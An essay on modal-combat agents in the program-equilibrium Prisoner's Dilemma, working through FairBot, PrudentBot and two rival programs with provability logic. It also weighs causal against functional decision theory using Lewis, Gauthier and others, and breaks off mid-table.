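Programs A and B both look like sensible ways to play. Program A first checks for contradictions in PA, then follows Slepnev's 2010 rule of cooperating when the two moves provably match. Program B, which the commenter also credited to Slepnev, cooperates when the opponent would provably cooperate in return, unless the opponent would provably cooperate even if B defected.

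Slepnev's rule on its own is equivalent to FairBot's, so program A differs from FairBot only in its check for contradictions. The check is there because the rule alone would make the program cooperate with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Against such an opponent, "our moves match" means the same as "I cooperate", so the rule makes the program cooperate if PA proves that it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this.

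One participant in the thread found this disturbing. If you can prove that your opponent cooperates if and only if you do, it seems obvious that you should cooperate, but the same reasoning leads you to cooperate with CooperateBot. Another participant replied that the "if" in these proofs is too weak. In logic, "you cooperate if and only if I do" is true whenever the two moves match, even if the opponent would have cooperated anyway.

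With the check in place, Löb's theorem leads to defection instead. Suppose PA proves that A defects against CooperateBot. Then either PA is inconsistent, or it doesn't also prove that the moves match. A defects in both cases, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that A defects. Program B reaches the same result more directly, because "if I defect, CooperateBot cooperates" is always provable.

Both programs also cooperate with copies of themselves. But when either of them plays FairBot, both sides defect.

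### Working out a match on a chain of worlds

There is a way to calculate these outcomes without searching for proofs. Imagine a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each statement about the players' moves is true or false at each world, and one rule governs the box:

□φ is true at a world if φ is true at every lower-numbered world.

Nothing is lower than world 0, so every statement that starts with a box is true there, including □⊥, which means "PA proves a contradiction". World 0 therefore represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 isn't, and so on. If PA is sound, all these theories are consistent, and the actual outcome of a match is the one that holds at all sufficiently high worlds.

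The chain also shows what each theory can prove about a match between modal agents. PA proves a statement about the agents' moves if it is true at every world. PA+1 proves it if it is true from world 1 upwards, and PA+n if it is true from world n upwards.

Logicians call this kind of method Kripke semantics. According to a comment in the 2013 thread, it takes far less computation in practice than searching through all proofs. The forum post *A primer on provability logic* says that a computer can always decide whether a formula of this logic is provable. Deciding this is very hard in the worst case, but Barasz and Herreshoff's program was fast enough to check the examples in their paper.

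When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates at a world if the other cooperates at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so both cooperate there. They therefore cooperate at world 1, and likewise at every higher world. Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at world 0, because an inconsistent PA proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. From world 1 upwards FairBot defects, because DefectBot defected at world 0.

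Now take program A against FairBot.

- At world 0, PA proves a contradiction, so A defects. FairBot cooperates, as it does with everyone at world 0.
- At world 1, A cooperates only if the moves matched at every lower world. They didn't match at world 0, so A defects. FairBot cooperates only if A cooperated at every lower world, and A defected at world 0, so FairBot defects too.
- At every higher world, the moves at world 0 still prevent both players from cooperating, so both defect.

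Program B's action takes longer to settle. B cooperates at a world if the statement "if B cooperates, FairBot cooperates" is true at every lower world and the statement "if B defects, FairBot cooperates" is false at one or more lower worlds.

| World | B | FairBot | "If B cooperates, FairBot cooperates" | "If B defects, FairBot cooperates" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | true | true |
| 1 | D | D | true | false |
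| 2 | C | D | false | true |
| 3 and above | D | D | true | false |

B cooperates at world 2, but FairBot defects there because B defects at the two lower worlds. The first conditional is therefore false at world 2, so B defects from world 3 onwards and each player gets 1.

Each program does better against a copy of itself. Program A's move always matches its copy's, so A cooperates if PA is consistent. For B, "if I defect, my copy cooperates" is equivalent to "I cooperate", so its rule becomes B(B) ↔ ¬□B(B). This means B cooperates with its copy exactly when PA can't prove that it does. The statement that B cooperates with its copy therefore has the same form as the sentence Gödel used to prove his incompleteness theorem, and it is true but unprovable if PA is consistent. Two copies of either program cooperate at every world except world 0, and they get 2 each.

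Program A's rule becomes clearer if we remove the reference to A's own move. A theorem about provability logic, which *A primer on provability logic* explains, guarantees that this is always possible when that move appears only inside boxes. The result is

A(X) ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □(X(A) ↔ ¬□⊥).

A cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that the opponent cooperates if and only if PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates whether or not PA is consistent. FairBot fails it because it would cooperate with anyone if PA were inconsistent.

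### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

Barasz and colleagues proved that no better rule can repair program A if the repaired program is a modal agent of rank 0, one that considers only how the opponent treats it. This is Theorem 4.10 in their paper and Theorem 4.1 in the preprint.

**Theorem 4.10.** If PA proves that a modal agent of rank 0 cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

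The theorem covers every case of mutual cooperation with FairBot, since FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. To prove the theorem, let X be the agent. Because X has rank 0, there is a formula φ such that X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for every opponent Z, so the only thing about the opponent that affects what X does is the opponent's move towards X.

1. Suppose PA proves X(FB), that is, that X cooperates with FairBot.
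2. Then PA also proves □X(FB). By FairBot's definition this is equivalent to FB(X), so PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, since CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. So PA proves that FB(X) and CB(X), the corresponding statement about CooperateBot, are equivalent.
4. In provability logic we can replace a statement with a provably equivalent one anywhere in a formula, even inside a box. So PA proves φ(FB(X)) ↔ φ(CB(X)), which means X(FB) ↔ X(CB).
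5. By lines 1 and 4, PA proves X(CB).

If an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return. Such an agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot if its move depends only on how its opponent treats it.

Programs A and B both defect against CooperateBot, and both have rank 0 because we can remove the references to their own moves. A participant in the thread pointed out that, by the theorem, FairBot must therefore defect against both.

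A designer of modal agents would like to have three things:

- mutual cooperation with FairBot;
- defection against CooperateBot;
- a rule that depends only on how the opponent treats the agent itself.

The theorem shows that no program can have all of these properties. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and programs A and B defect against FairBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot, but its rule also depends on how its opponent treats DefectBot.

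Another option is a program outside the class of modal agents that compares its opponent's text with CooperateBot's, defects if they match, and otherwise follows FairBot's rule. But it would cooperate with any version of CooperateBot that was written differently, and the same reliance on exact text made CliqueBot unattractive.

People have kept looking for a program that avoids the choice. One reader of the 2013 post suggested that PrudentBot should first look for a proof that it defects while its opponent cooperates, and defect if it finds one. If it doesn't, then like FairBot, it would look for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Someone pointed out in reply that FairBot would defect against this program. To prove that the program cooperates, FairBot would have to prove in PA that the first search fails, and PA can't prove that.

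*Yet More Modal Combat*, a later forum post, describes a program that uses two proof systems, one weaker than the other. The program defects if the weak system proves that its opponent cooperates. If only the strong system proves this, the program cooperates. The weak system can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so the program defects against CooperateBot. A commenter noted that if the weak system is PA, this program and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other. Another commenter said that one could accept this result and give up on such FairBots, but felt this went too far in defecting against players who obviously cooperate.

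One partial solution, proposed in the 2013 thread, is to limit the program's first search to proofs shorter than some length N. A FairBot with enough time could then check all of these proofs, establish that the search fails, and go on to prove that the program cooperates. But the reply was that proving "there is no proof shorter than N" itself takes a proof of length at least N. The program could therefore exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBots that search long enough, but it would never cooperate with a FairBot that stops searching at length N.

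### How PrudentBot gets both

PrudentBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the axiom ¬□⊥, so PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from ¬□⊥. With PB for PrudentBot and DB for DefectBot, the rule is

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

The first condition is FairBot's. The second is a test of whether the opponent cooperates even with a defector.

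CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1, if consistent, can't prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore fails PrudentBot's second test, and PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

PrudentBot's cooperation with FairBot takes a few more steps.

1. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA also proves that DefectBot defects, so this would make PA inconsistent. Hence FB(DB) ↔ □⊥.
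2. PA+1 has the axiom ¬□⊥, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot passes the second test, and PA can verify that it does.
3. Only the first condition remains, so PA proves PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB).
4. By FairBot's definition, PA proves FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB).
5. Lines 3 and 4 are the rules for two FairBots playing each other. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both cooperate.

The second test needs PA+1 because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Proving that would amount to proving PA's own consistency. If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it would defect against FairBot.

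Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, so each passes the other's second test, and they then play as two FairBots would.

The payoffs to the program at the left of each row are as follows.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
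| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Programs A and B cooperate with each other and with themselves, so the table splits into two groups. At world 0 in the chain of worlds, every box is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate at world 0, and A and B defect. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only with opponents that cooperate with them at every world, including world 0, so they defect against A and B. A and B are unexploitable, so they defect in return.

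PrudentBot's advantage over A therefore depends on the other entrants. It gets one more point than A against FairBot and PrudentBot, and one fewer against A and B. A supporter of A could reasonably complain that FairBot is on the list of required partners and A isn't.

### What PrudentBot gives up

PrudentBot's use of DefectBot as the test case is hard to justify on principle. The test should determine whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected, but it instead checks how the opponent plays against a different program. The opponent's treatment of DefectBot is decent evidence of how it would treat a defecting PrudentBot, but the two could differ.

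Theorem 4.10 shows that a modal agent of rank 0 that defects against CooperateBot can't reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. An agent that considers only its own match has rank 0, however many hypothetical moves of its own it considers. PrudentBot therefore can't achieve both results just by considering what its opponent would do if PrudentBot itself provably defected, though that would be more natural. A modal agent that achieves both must look at a third party of some kind.

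*Yet More Modal Combat* raises a more practical worry. Suppose the players are real computers and the opponent is intelligent. PrudentBot's test then concerns a situation in which someone has replaced PrudentBot's code with DefectBot's. The opponent might notice the replacement and decide that investigating it was more important than the game. A commenter replied that none of this appears in the formal model, where the opponent's move against DefectBot is just its move in another match. That seems right for the mathematics, but the worry would still apply for anyone who used PrudentBot as a model for how real agents should reason.

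PrudentBot also defects against some good partners. One is the unexploitable program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program and FairBot cooperate with each other, but a comment on *Is there only one FairBot* points out that PrudentBot defects against it. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates if PA proves □⊥, which would mean that PA+1 was inconsistent. PrudentBot needs a proof in PA+1 that the program defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency to provide one, which it can't do. PrudentBot and the program therefore get 1 each, whereas FairBot would have got 2 against the same program.

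The same difficulty affects PrudentBots that use different theories. A commenter in the 2013 thread first said without qualification that they would cooperate, then corrected this. Each PrudentBot looks for a proof of cooperation in one theory and runs the DefectBot test in a stronger one. Two PrudentBots cooperate if and only if each one's stronger theory can prove that the other's weaker theory is consistent. So a PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 doesn't cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, since PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. Both get 1, although their programmers differed only in the theories they chose.

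A fairly good remedy, recommended in the correction, is to look for cooperation in PA and run the DefectBot test in PA+N for some large N. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates with one that uses PA and PA+1, and with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000. It would also cooperate with the program from the *Is there only one FairBot* discussion, because PA+2 can prove that this program defects against DefectBot. The correction's author saw no simple downside to this remedy. Another participant suggested using set theory with extra axioms, which would work even better in practice, though provability logic could no longer describe the resulting program.

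No finite N solves the problem completely. If a program cooperates when "PA proves that PA proves that..." holds to a depth of N+1, PA+N can't prove that it defects against DefectBot. But few people would submit such a program, and the extra point against every CooperateBot outweighs the lost cooperation with it.

### Programs A and B with different limits

Programs A and B also have trouble with mismatched copies, and their problem is harder to fix. The versions in the table search through all proofs, but real programs have to stop at some proof length. A commenter argued that two copies of A no longer cooperate if they stop at slightly different lengths.

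Suppose the first copy searches proofs up to a certain length, and the second searches slightly longer ones. If PA had a contradiction that was too long for the first copy to find but not for the second, the second would find it and defect, while the first might not. A proof that their moves match must therefore show that PA has no such contradiction. A version of Gödel's theorem for proofs of limited length implies that any proof of this is too long for the copies to find. Neither copy finds a proof that the moves match, so both defect. The commenter thought that program B had a similar problem.

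The chain of worlds gives a precise counterpart without limits on length. Suppose one copy of A uses PA throughout and the other uses PA+1.

- At world 0 both theories are inconsistent, so both copies defect.
- At world 1 PA is consistent and PA+1 isn't. The first copy cooperates, because the moves matched at world 0. The second finds a contradiction in PA+1 and defects.
- From world 2 upwards both copies defect, because the moves failed to match at world 1.

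Two FairBots in the same position cooperate at every world. FairBots with different length limits also cooperate if both limits are high enough. FairBot cooperates because it finds a proof, whereas A cooperates partly because it has found no contradiction, which is much harder for the other copy to establish.

Someone in the thread suggested that A and B could look for reasons to cooperate in a much stronger theory than the one they use to look for reasons to defect. This resembles the remedy for PrudentBot, but it doesn't work for A. If A checks for contradictions in PA but looks for matching moves in PA+1, it goes back to cooperating with CooperateBot, as one of the replies predicted. A still defects at world 0, but what PA+1 proves doesn't depend on world 0, so A cooperates from world 1 upwards. B still defects against CooperateBot whichever theories it uses. The proposer also asked whether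 decision theory offered any justification for the change, but no reply gave one.

This is a better objection to A than its failure to cooperate with FairBot, because it doesn't assume that FairBot is special. In the table, A belongs to a group as large as FairBot's. But if small differences between copies are enough to stop them from cooperating, A loses much of FairBot's advantage over CliqueBot.

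### Does FairBot punish A unfairly?

A and B's designer argued that cooperating with FairBot is rational unless FairBot's proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves that everyone cooperates, so FairBot becomes a CooperateBot, and a good program should defect. But a consistent FairBot can't prove that its own system is consistent. It therefore can't rule out the case where the program defects, so it finds no proof of cooperation and defects. The program is unexploitable, so it defects too. On this view, FairBot "unfairly punishes" the program for a correct decision about a different case.

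This describes the match between A and FairBot accurately. World 0 is the inconsistent case, and A does get 3 there. FairBot defects at every higher world because A defected at world 0. If the argument has a flaw, it must be the claim that defecting at world 0 was correct.

We can test the claim by working out what that decision earns. Let q be the probability you assign to PA being inconsistent. You choose in advance how to play against FairBot if PA is consistent and how to play if it is inconsistent, and FairBot responds to the whole policy.

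| Policy | Payoff if PA is inconsistent | Payoff if PA is consistent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably cooperate in both cases | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect in both cases | 3 | 1 | 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q |
| Defect only if PA is inconsistent | 3 | 0 | 3q |

No program can achieve the ideal against FairBot, which is to defect if PA is inconsistent and get mutual cooperation otherwise. If a program tries this, PA can't prove that it cooperates, so it gets 0 when PA is consistent. Program A does better by defecting against FairBot in both cases, but this beats provable cooperation only if 1 + 2q > 2, that is, if q > 1/2.

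Hardly anyone thinks PA is more likely to be inconsistent than consistent. If q is one in a thousand, which many mathematicians would consider far too high, A's policy earns 1.002 and cooperation earns 2. For a FairBot that runs on a real computer, the relevant probability is even lower, because a contradiction matters only if its proof is short enough for FairBot's search to find.

A defender of A could answer that the calculation considers only one opponent. A checks for contradictions to avoid cooperating with CooperateBot, not to bet that PA is inconsistent, and the check earns it an extra point each time it plays CooperateBot. In a field of CooperateBots and FairBots, A would do better than FairBot if most of its opponents were CooperateBots. This is a fair reply when the alternatives all have rank 0, because Theorem 4.10 shows that such agents can't both exploit CooperateBot and achieve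 mutual cooperation with FairBot. But PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against FairBot, so an agent can exploit CooperateBot without taking A's loss against FairBot.

The defender could also point out that PrudentBot needs a similar excuse, since some programs defect against it because of how it treats third parties. In announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire considers whether an agent might still count as optimal if it makes the right decision in every case, even when others punish it for some of those decisions. A's defender can ask for the same allowance, since FairBot defects because of what A would do if PA were inconsistent. The excuse is weaker for A, though, because PrudentBot gains points by exploiting CooperateBots, which are easy to find, whereas A gains points by defecting against an inconsistent FairBot only if PA really is inconsistent.

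A more promising defence is that A shouldn't be judged as if it chose a whole policy in advance. If PA is inconsistent, FairBot cooperates whatever A does, and A gets 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating. If PA is consistent, FairBot finds no proof that A cooperates, so it defects, and A gets 1 by defecting instead of 0 by cooperating. A therefore makes the better move in each case, taking FairBot's move as given. Supporters of logical decision theories can't use this defence, because they hold that an agent should choose as if its decision settled what PA proves. Causal decision theorists can, but they would recommend defecting against FairBot even if they were certain that PA was consistent.

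## Is it rational to defect once FairBot's answer is fixed?

A causal decision theorist can defend defection without doubting PA. Suppose FairBot has read the agent's source code and finished its search, and the agent must now choose its move. The agent knows how FairBot works but not what the search found. Let x be the agent's probability that FairBot found a proof and therefore cooperates.

- If the agent cooperates, it gets 2 with probability x and otherwise 0, so it expects 2x.
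- If the agent defects, it gets 3 with probability x and otherwise 1, so it expects 3x + (1 − x) = 2x + 1.

Defecting earns exactly one more point than cooperating, whatever x is. Both calculations use the same x because the agent's move can't influence FairBot's search, which is already over.

The argument doesn't depend on FairBot finishing first. Even if FairBot ran its search an hour after the agent moved, it would still read the agent's source code, not the agent's move, and no act can change which proofs exist in PA.

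David Hume described a similar situation long before anyone wrote down the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his example of two farmers who need each other's help, one with corn that is ripe today and the other with corn that will be ripe tomorrow. Once the first farmer has his harvest in, he gains nothing by helping his neighbour. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him today, so both lose their harvests. The agent is like the first farmer once his harvest is in. FairBot is like the neighbour, who must decide whether to help before getting anything back, except that FairBot relies on a proof instead of a guess about character.

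### FairBot as a Newcomb problem

In Newcomb's problem, you can take just an opaque box or also take a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the contents are already settled and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

A match against FairBot can be described as a version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds 1 point. The opaque box holds 2 points if FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and is empty otherwise. Cooperating means taking only the opaque box, and defecting means taking both.

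| | FairBot found a proof, so the opaque box holds 2 | FairBot found no proof, so the opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate: take the opaque box | 2 | 0 |
| Defect: take both boxes | 3 | 1 |

These are the agent's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cell by cell. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are always the same. He described each prisoner's situation by three conditions:

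1. You are offered a small sum, which you can take or leave.
2. You may also get a large sum, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it.
3. You get the large sum if and only if the other prisoner leaves his small sum.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two conditions, but the large sum depends on a prediction that you will leave the small one. Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition too, because the money only has to depend on some process whose outcome could support a prediction, such as watching what a replica of you does in the same situation. The process doesn't have to come before your choice, and nobody has to form a belief about what you will do. Another person in your position is a rough replica of you, so the other prisoner can serve as the predictor.

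FairBot fits Newcomb's problem in fewer steps because it doesn't need to resemble the agent. The outcome of its proof search already supports a prediction. Lewis imagined an automated version of the problem, in which a computer sends a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box.

Unlike the usual predictor, FairBot can be wrong only about agents that cooperate, provided PA is sound. It is wrong about such an agent if PA doesn't prove that the agent cooperates. This matters to evidential decision theory, which ranks each act by the payoff you should expect on learning that you had performed it. Let p be the probability that PA proves the agent cooperates, given that the agent cooperates. Evidential decision theory values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 1, so it recommends cooperating only if p is more than 1/2.

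This agrees with Lewis's general formula. If r is the small sum divided by the large one, evidential and causal decision theory disagree when the predictor's reliability, averaged over the two choices, exceeds (1 + r)/2. With Newcomb's usual sums the threshold is 0.5005, so the theories disagree even if the predictor is barely better than chance. Here r is 1/2 and the threshold is 0.75. FairBot's average reliability exceeds that if it is right about more than half of cooperators.

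Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, both cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that the two problems differ significantly. One could also ask why the payoff of 3 should affect an agent's choice against FairBot, since an agent that trusts PA knows it will never get 3.

Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* gives a causal decision theorist's answer by separating two kinds of conditional. "If I defect, FairBot will turn out to have defected" is true, and it persuades people to cooperate. Causal decision theorists rely on another conditional, which is also true on the ordinary reading that holds fixed whatever the act can't influence: "If I were to defect, I would get one more point than if I cooperated."

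The second conditional is hard to picture when the agent is a program. If PA has proved that the program cooperates, the program can defect only if the machine running it malfunctions, perhaps because a bit flips at the last moment. Such a malfunction is physically possible and leaves the mathematics unchanged, and defecting this way would earn 3. Logical decision theories instead use a counterfactual in which the machine works properly but the mathematical fact about the program's output is different, so FairBot's search would also have gone differently.

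### Choosing a program

Causal decision theory gives the opposite advice to someone who is choosing which program to submit and knows that the opponent will be FairBot.

| Program submitted | FairBot's move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with FairBot, and PA proves it | C | 2 |
| Cooperates with FairBot, but PA doesn't prove it | D | 0 |
| Defects against FairBot | D | 1 |

A programmer who follows causal decision theory would submit a program that provably cooperates, because the choice of program influences FairBot's move. A program that itself followed causal decision theory when it moved would defect and get a payoff of 1, so the programmer would not submit one.

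The programmer and the agent about to move have different options, so there is no contradiction here. But the difference can make an agent that can rewrite its own code behave oddly. Suppose a causal decision theorist learns on Monday that it will play two FairBots, one that read its code on Sunday and one that will read it on Tuesday. It should rewrite itself so that it provably cooperates with the second FairBot, and earn 2. Rewriting can't affect what the first one read, so it should defect in that match and get 1. A follower of a logical decision theory whose cooperation was provable all along gets 2 in each match without needing to rewrite itself.

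Critics of causal decision theory consider this line between Sunday and Tuesday arbitrary. They ask why an agent that will stop acting on the theory in most future matches shouldn't give it up altogether. A causal decision theorist can reply that the line is in the right place, because rewriting the code on Monday earns a point from the second FairBot and nothing from the first. I think this reply is consistent, but it will only satisfy someone who already thinks influence is what matters.

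The FairBot requirement is therefore ambiguous. Causal decision theory meets it if a theory must recommend submitting a program that cooperates with FairBot, but not if a theory must recommend cooperating once FairBot has read the code. The requirement can also apply to dispositions, or standing tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. Causal decision theory recommends acquiring a disposition to cooperate before FairBot reads the code, but still implies that the cooperative act is irrational.

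Many philosophers are comfortable with this combination. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. On this view it can be rational to build an agent that will act irrationally, just as it can be rational, if someone pays you enough, to take a drug that will make you behave strangely. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction between what makes an act right and how people should decide. A utilitarian can think that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and also that people who constantly calculate consequences do more harm than good. Few people think this alone refutes utilitarianism.

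### Do the cooperators' higher payoffs show that they are right?

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, denies that a good program can require an irrational act. As Schwarz explains it, an agent that follows the theory considers what would happen if the theory recommended each act, rather than what would happen if the agent performed it. So if PA can prove that the agent will do what the theory recommends, the theory recommends cooperating, whether FairBot read the agent's code on Sunday or will read it on Tuesday.

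The best case for this theory is that its followers do better against FairBot and never have to arrange for their future selves to ignore its advice. If a theory's followers keep wanting to replace it, the theory seems to leave out part of what they want.

Lewis knew the payoff part of this argument from Newcomb's problem. He wrote that people who take one box taunt those who take both by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart. He answered that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Those who took both boxes never had a choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were empty.

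The same answer works for FairBot. An agent that defects faces a FairBot that has also defected, so it chooses between 1 and 0, and takes 1. A provable cooperator faces a FairBot that has cooperated, so it chooses between 3 and 2, and takes 2. The cooperator ends up with more but takes the worse of its two options, which loses it a point, while the defector's choice gains it one. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) develops a new causal theory along related lines, on which long-run wealth creation, rather than long-run wealth, is a sign of rationality.

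Lewis's case would be stronger if both sides had to admit that a predictor can reward irrationality. He tried to show this by imagining a predictor who fills the opaque box only for people who make the choice that evidential decision theory considers irrational, but he found that no such predictor is possible.

To see why, use the payoffs from the FairBot version. Let a be the probability that the opaque box is full given that you take it alone, and b the probability that it is full given that you take both. Evidential decision theory values the first choice at 2a and the second at 2b + 1. There are three possibilities:

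- If 2a is greater, taking both boxes is irrational, so the predictor rewards people who take both. Then b is close to 1 and a is close to 0, which makes 2a smaller.
- If 2a is smaller, taking one box is irrational, so the predictor rewards people who take one. Then a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, which makes 2a greater.
- If the two are equal, neither choice is irrational and the box stays empty. Then a and b are both 0, so the values are 0 and 1, which are not equal.

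The predictor makes a choice rational by evidential standards when it announces a reward for that choice. A similar point holds for logical decision theories when the opponent responds only to what the agent provably does. For example, if a program cooperates exactly when PA proves that the agent defects, a provable defector gets 3 against it, and logical decision theories recommend defecting. One can design an opponent that penalises agents for following these theories, but whether that is a fair test is a separate question.

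Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff. He could consistently maintain that the cooperators' riches prove nothing, and they could consistently disagree. This seems right, but causal decision theorists still have to accept that they will predictably do worse in some situations because of acts they consider rational. As Lewis acknowledged, evidential decision theorists can't expect this when they choose. This difference counts against the causal view, though it doesn't make the view contradictory.

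### Binmore's bridge expert

In Ken Binmore's 1987 model, players exchange their code numbers, but he still rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. A simple argument for his conclusion is that reading the opponent's code tells you more about what the opponent will do, but once you know, defecting still earns one more point.

In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore makes a different point, about opponents who don't reason as you do. He warns against treating rational players like an "unlucky" bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have won if only his opponents had played correctly. He thinks a rational player should be able to exploit bad play.

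This counts against Hofstadter's cooperators, who assumed that everyone else would reason as they did. It also supports defecting against CooperateBot, but it gives no direct reason to defect against FairBot, which can't be exploited if PA is sound. The bridge expert's mistake was to misjudge his opponents. A causal decision theorist who defects against FairBot, gets 1, and insists that the play was correct may sound like him, but can predict FairBot's move perfectly and still have made the better reply to it.

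### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In the 1980s, David Gauthier tried to show that cooperating could be rational both as a disposition and as an act. He held that a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other, and that acting on it is then rational too. He recommended constrained maximization, which means cooperating with a player who would cooperate if you did, and otherwise defecting. If players can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximizers get 2 each, while two players who always choose the act with the higher payoff get 1 each.

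Gauthier called players "transparent" if their intentions are completely visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but that we can often predict each other well enough to count as "translucent." Players in the program game are about as transparent as players could be, because their source code is visible.

If we read "would cooperate if I did" as a provable implication, Gauthier's rule becomes FairBot's. Let A mean that the constrained maximizer cooperates and B that its opponent does. The rule is then

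A ↔ □(A → B).

Substituting □B for A, as with Payor's condition, gives □B ↔ □(□B → B). The left-to-right direction is elementary, and the converse is Löb's theorem stated inside PA, so the rule reduces to A ↔ □B.

Gauthier's critics objected that a disposition can be rational to acquire without being rational to act on. Suppose someone pays you ten million dollars to press a button that, for the next four hours, makes you disposed to tear out a handful of your hair whenever anyone shouts "Eureka!" Pressing the button is clearly rational. But when you are home with the money and your roommate shouts "Eureka!", tearing out your hair achieves nothing.

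This example shows that Gauthier can't rely on a general rule that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, but it is less damaging as an argument about FairBot. The eccentric pays for pressing the button and doesn't care whether the agent tears out their hair afterwards, whereas FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent will actually cooperate. Unless PA is unsound or the machine malfunctions, an agent can't gain FairBot's cooperation by being disposed to cooperate and then defect. Supporters of functional decision theory can therefore reject the hair-pulling and still cooperate with FairBot, because FairBot's cooperation depends on the agent's act and the eccentric's payment doesn't. A causal decision theorist will answer that FairBot's cooperation, too, depends on nothing the agent can now influence.

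The philosopher Holly Smith pressed another objection, that two constrained maximizers have no way to start deciding. Each cooperates if the other will, so each has to know the other's decision before making its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says it is unclear how a program following Gauthier's rule would move against a copy of itself, or whether it would move at all. Peter Danielson, who approached the problem as one of designing players, wrote a program that approximates the rule and does cooperate with a copy of itself.

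Löb's theorem removes this circularity when each player cooperates if it can prove that the other will, as two FairBots do. So a defender of Gauthier can state an exact rule that needs no list of approved partners, and prove that two players who follow it cooperate.

One limit of the repair concerns the word "would". Danielson's favourite strategy, reciprocal cooperation, is to cooperate when the other player would cooperate if you did and would defect if you didn't. If we read these conditions as provable implications, the strategy becomes A ↔ □(A ↔ B), which is Slepnev's 2010 rule and therefore also equivalent to FairBot's. But reciprocal cooperation is supposed to exploit players who cooperate unconditionally, and Danielson's program for it gets 3 from them, while FairBot gets only 2. Reading "would" as provable implication loses a distinction that Gauthier and Danielson both needed, so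 a proof about FairBots doesn't automatically apply to the players they had in mind.

Löb's theorem doesn't show that cooperating is the rational way out of the circle, since it also leads to defection between programs that defect on finding a proof of defection. Nor does it answer the objection about dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why a player should expect another to carry out an intention if there is a benefit in ignoring it. The answer is easy for programs, because they just run their code and can't reconsider later. This makes their cooperation reliable by removing the choice that Gauthier was trying to defend. If the agent can reconsider after FairBot has finished its search, the causal argument for defecting applies again.

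### Objections to functional decision theory

Schwarz doubts that followers of functional decision theory do better. He gives the example of a person who can pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin. A follower of the theory would refuse, because people who wouldn't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the person is already being blackmailed, and that someone in that position does far better by paying.

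With FairBot, too, the result depends on how we compare agents. If we compare them after fixing FairBot's move, defectors always get one more point than cooperators. If we compare them over whole matches, provable cooperators do better. Schwarz accepts that the second comparison makes sense, but he thinks it answers an engineer's question about how to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. An engineer also has options besides changing the agent's decision theory, such as making a causal decision theorist care about the other player.

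To work out how much it would have to care, let w be the value it gives to each point the other player gets, with each of its own points worth 1.

| | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The other player cooperates | 2 + 2w | 3 |
| The other player defects | 3w | 1 + w |

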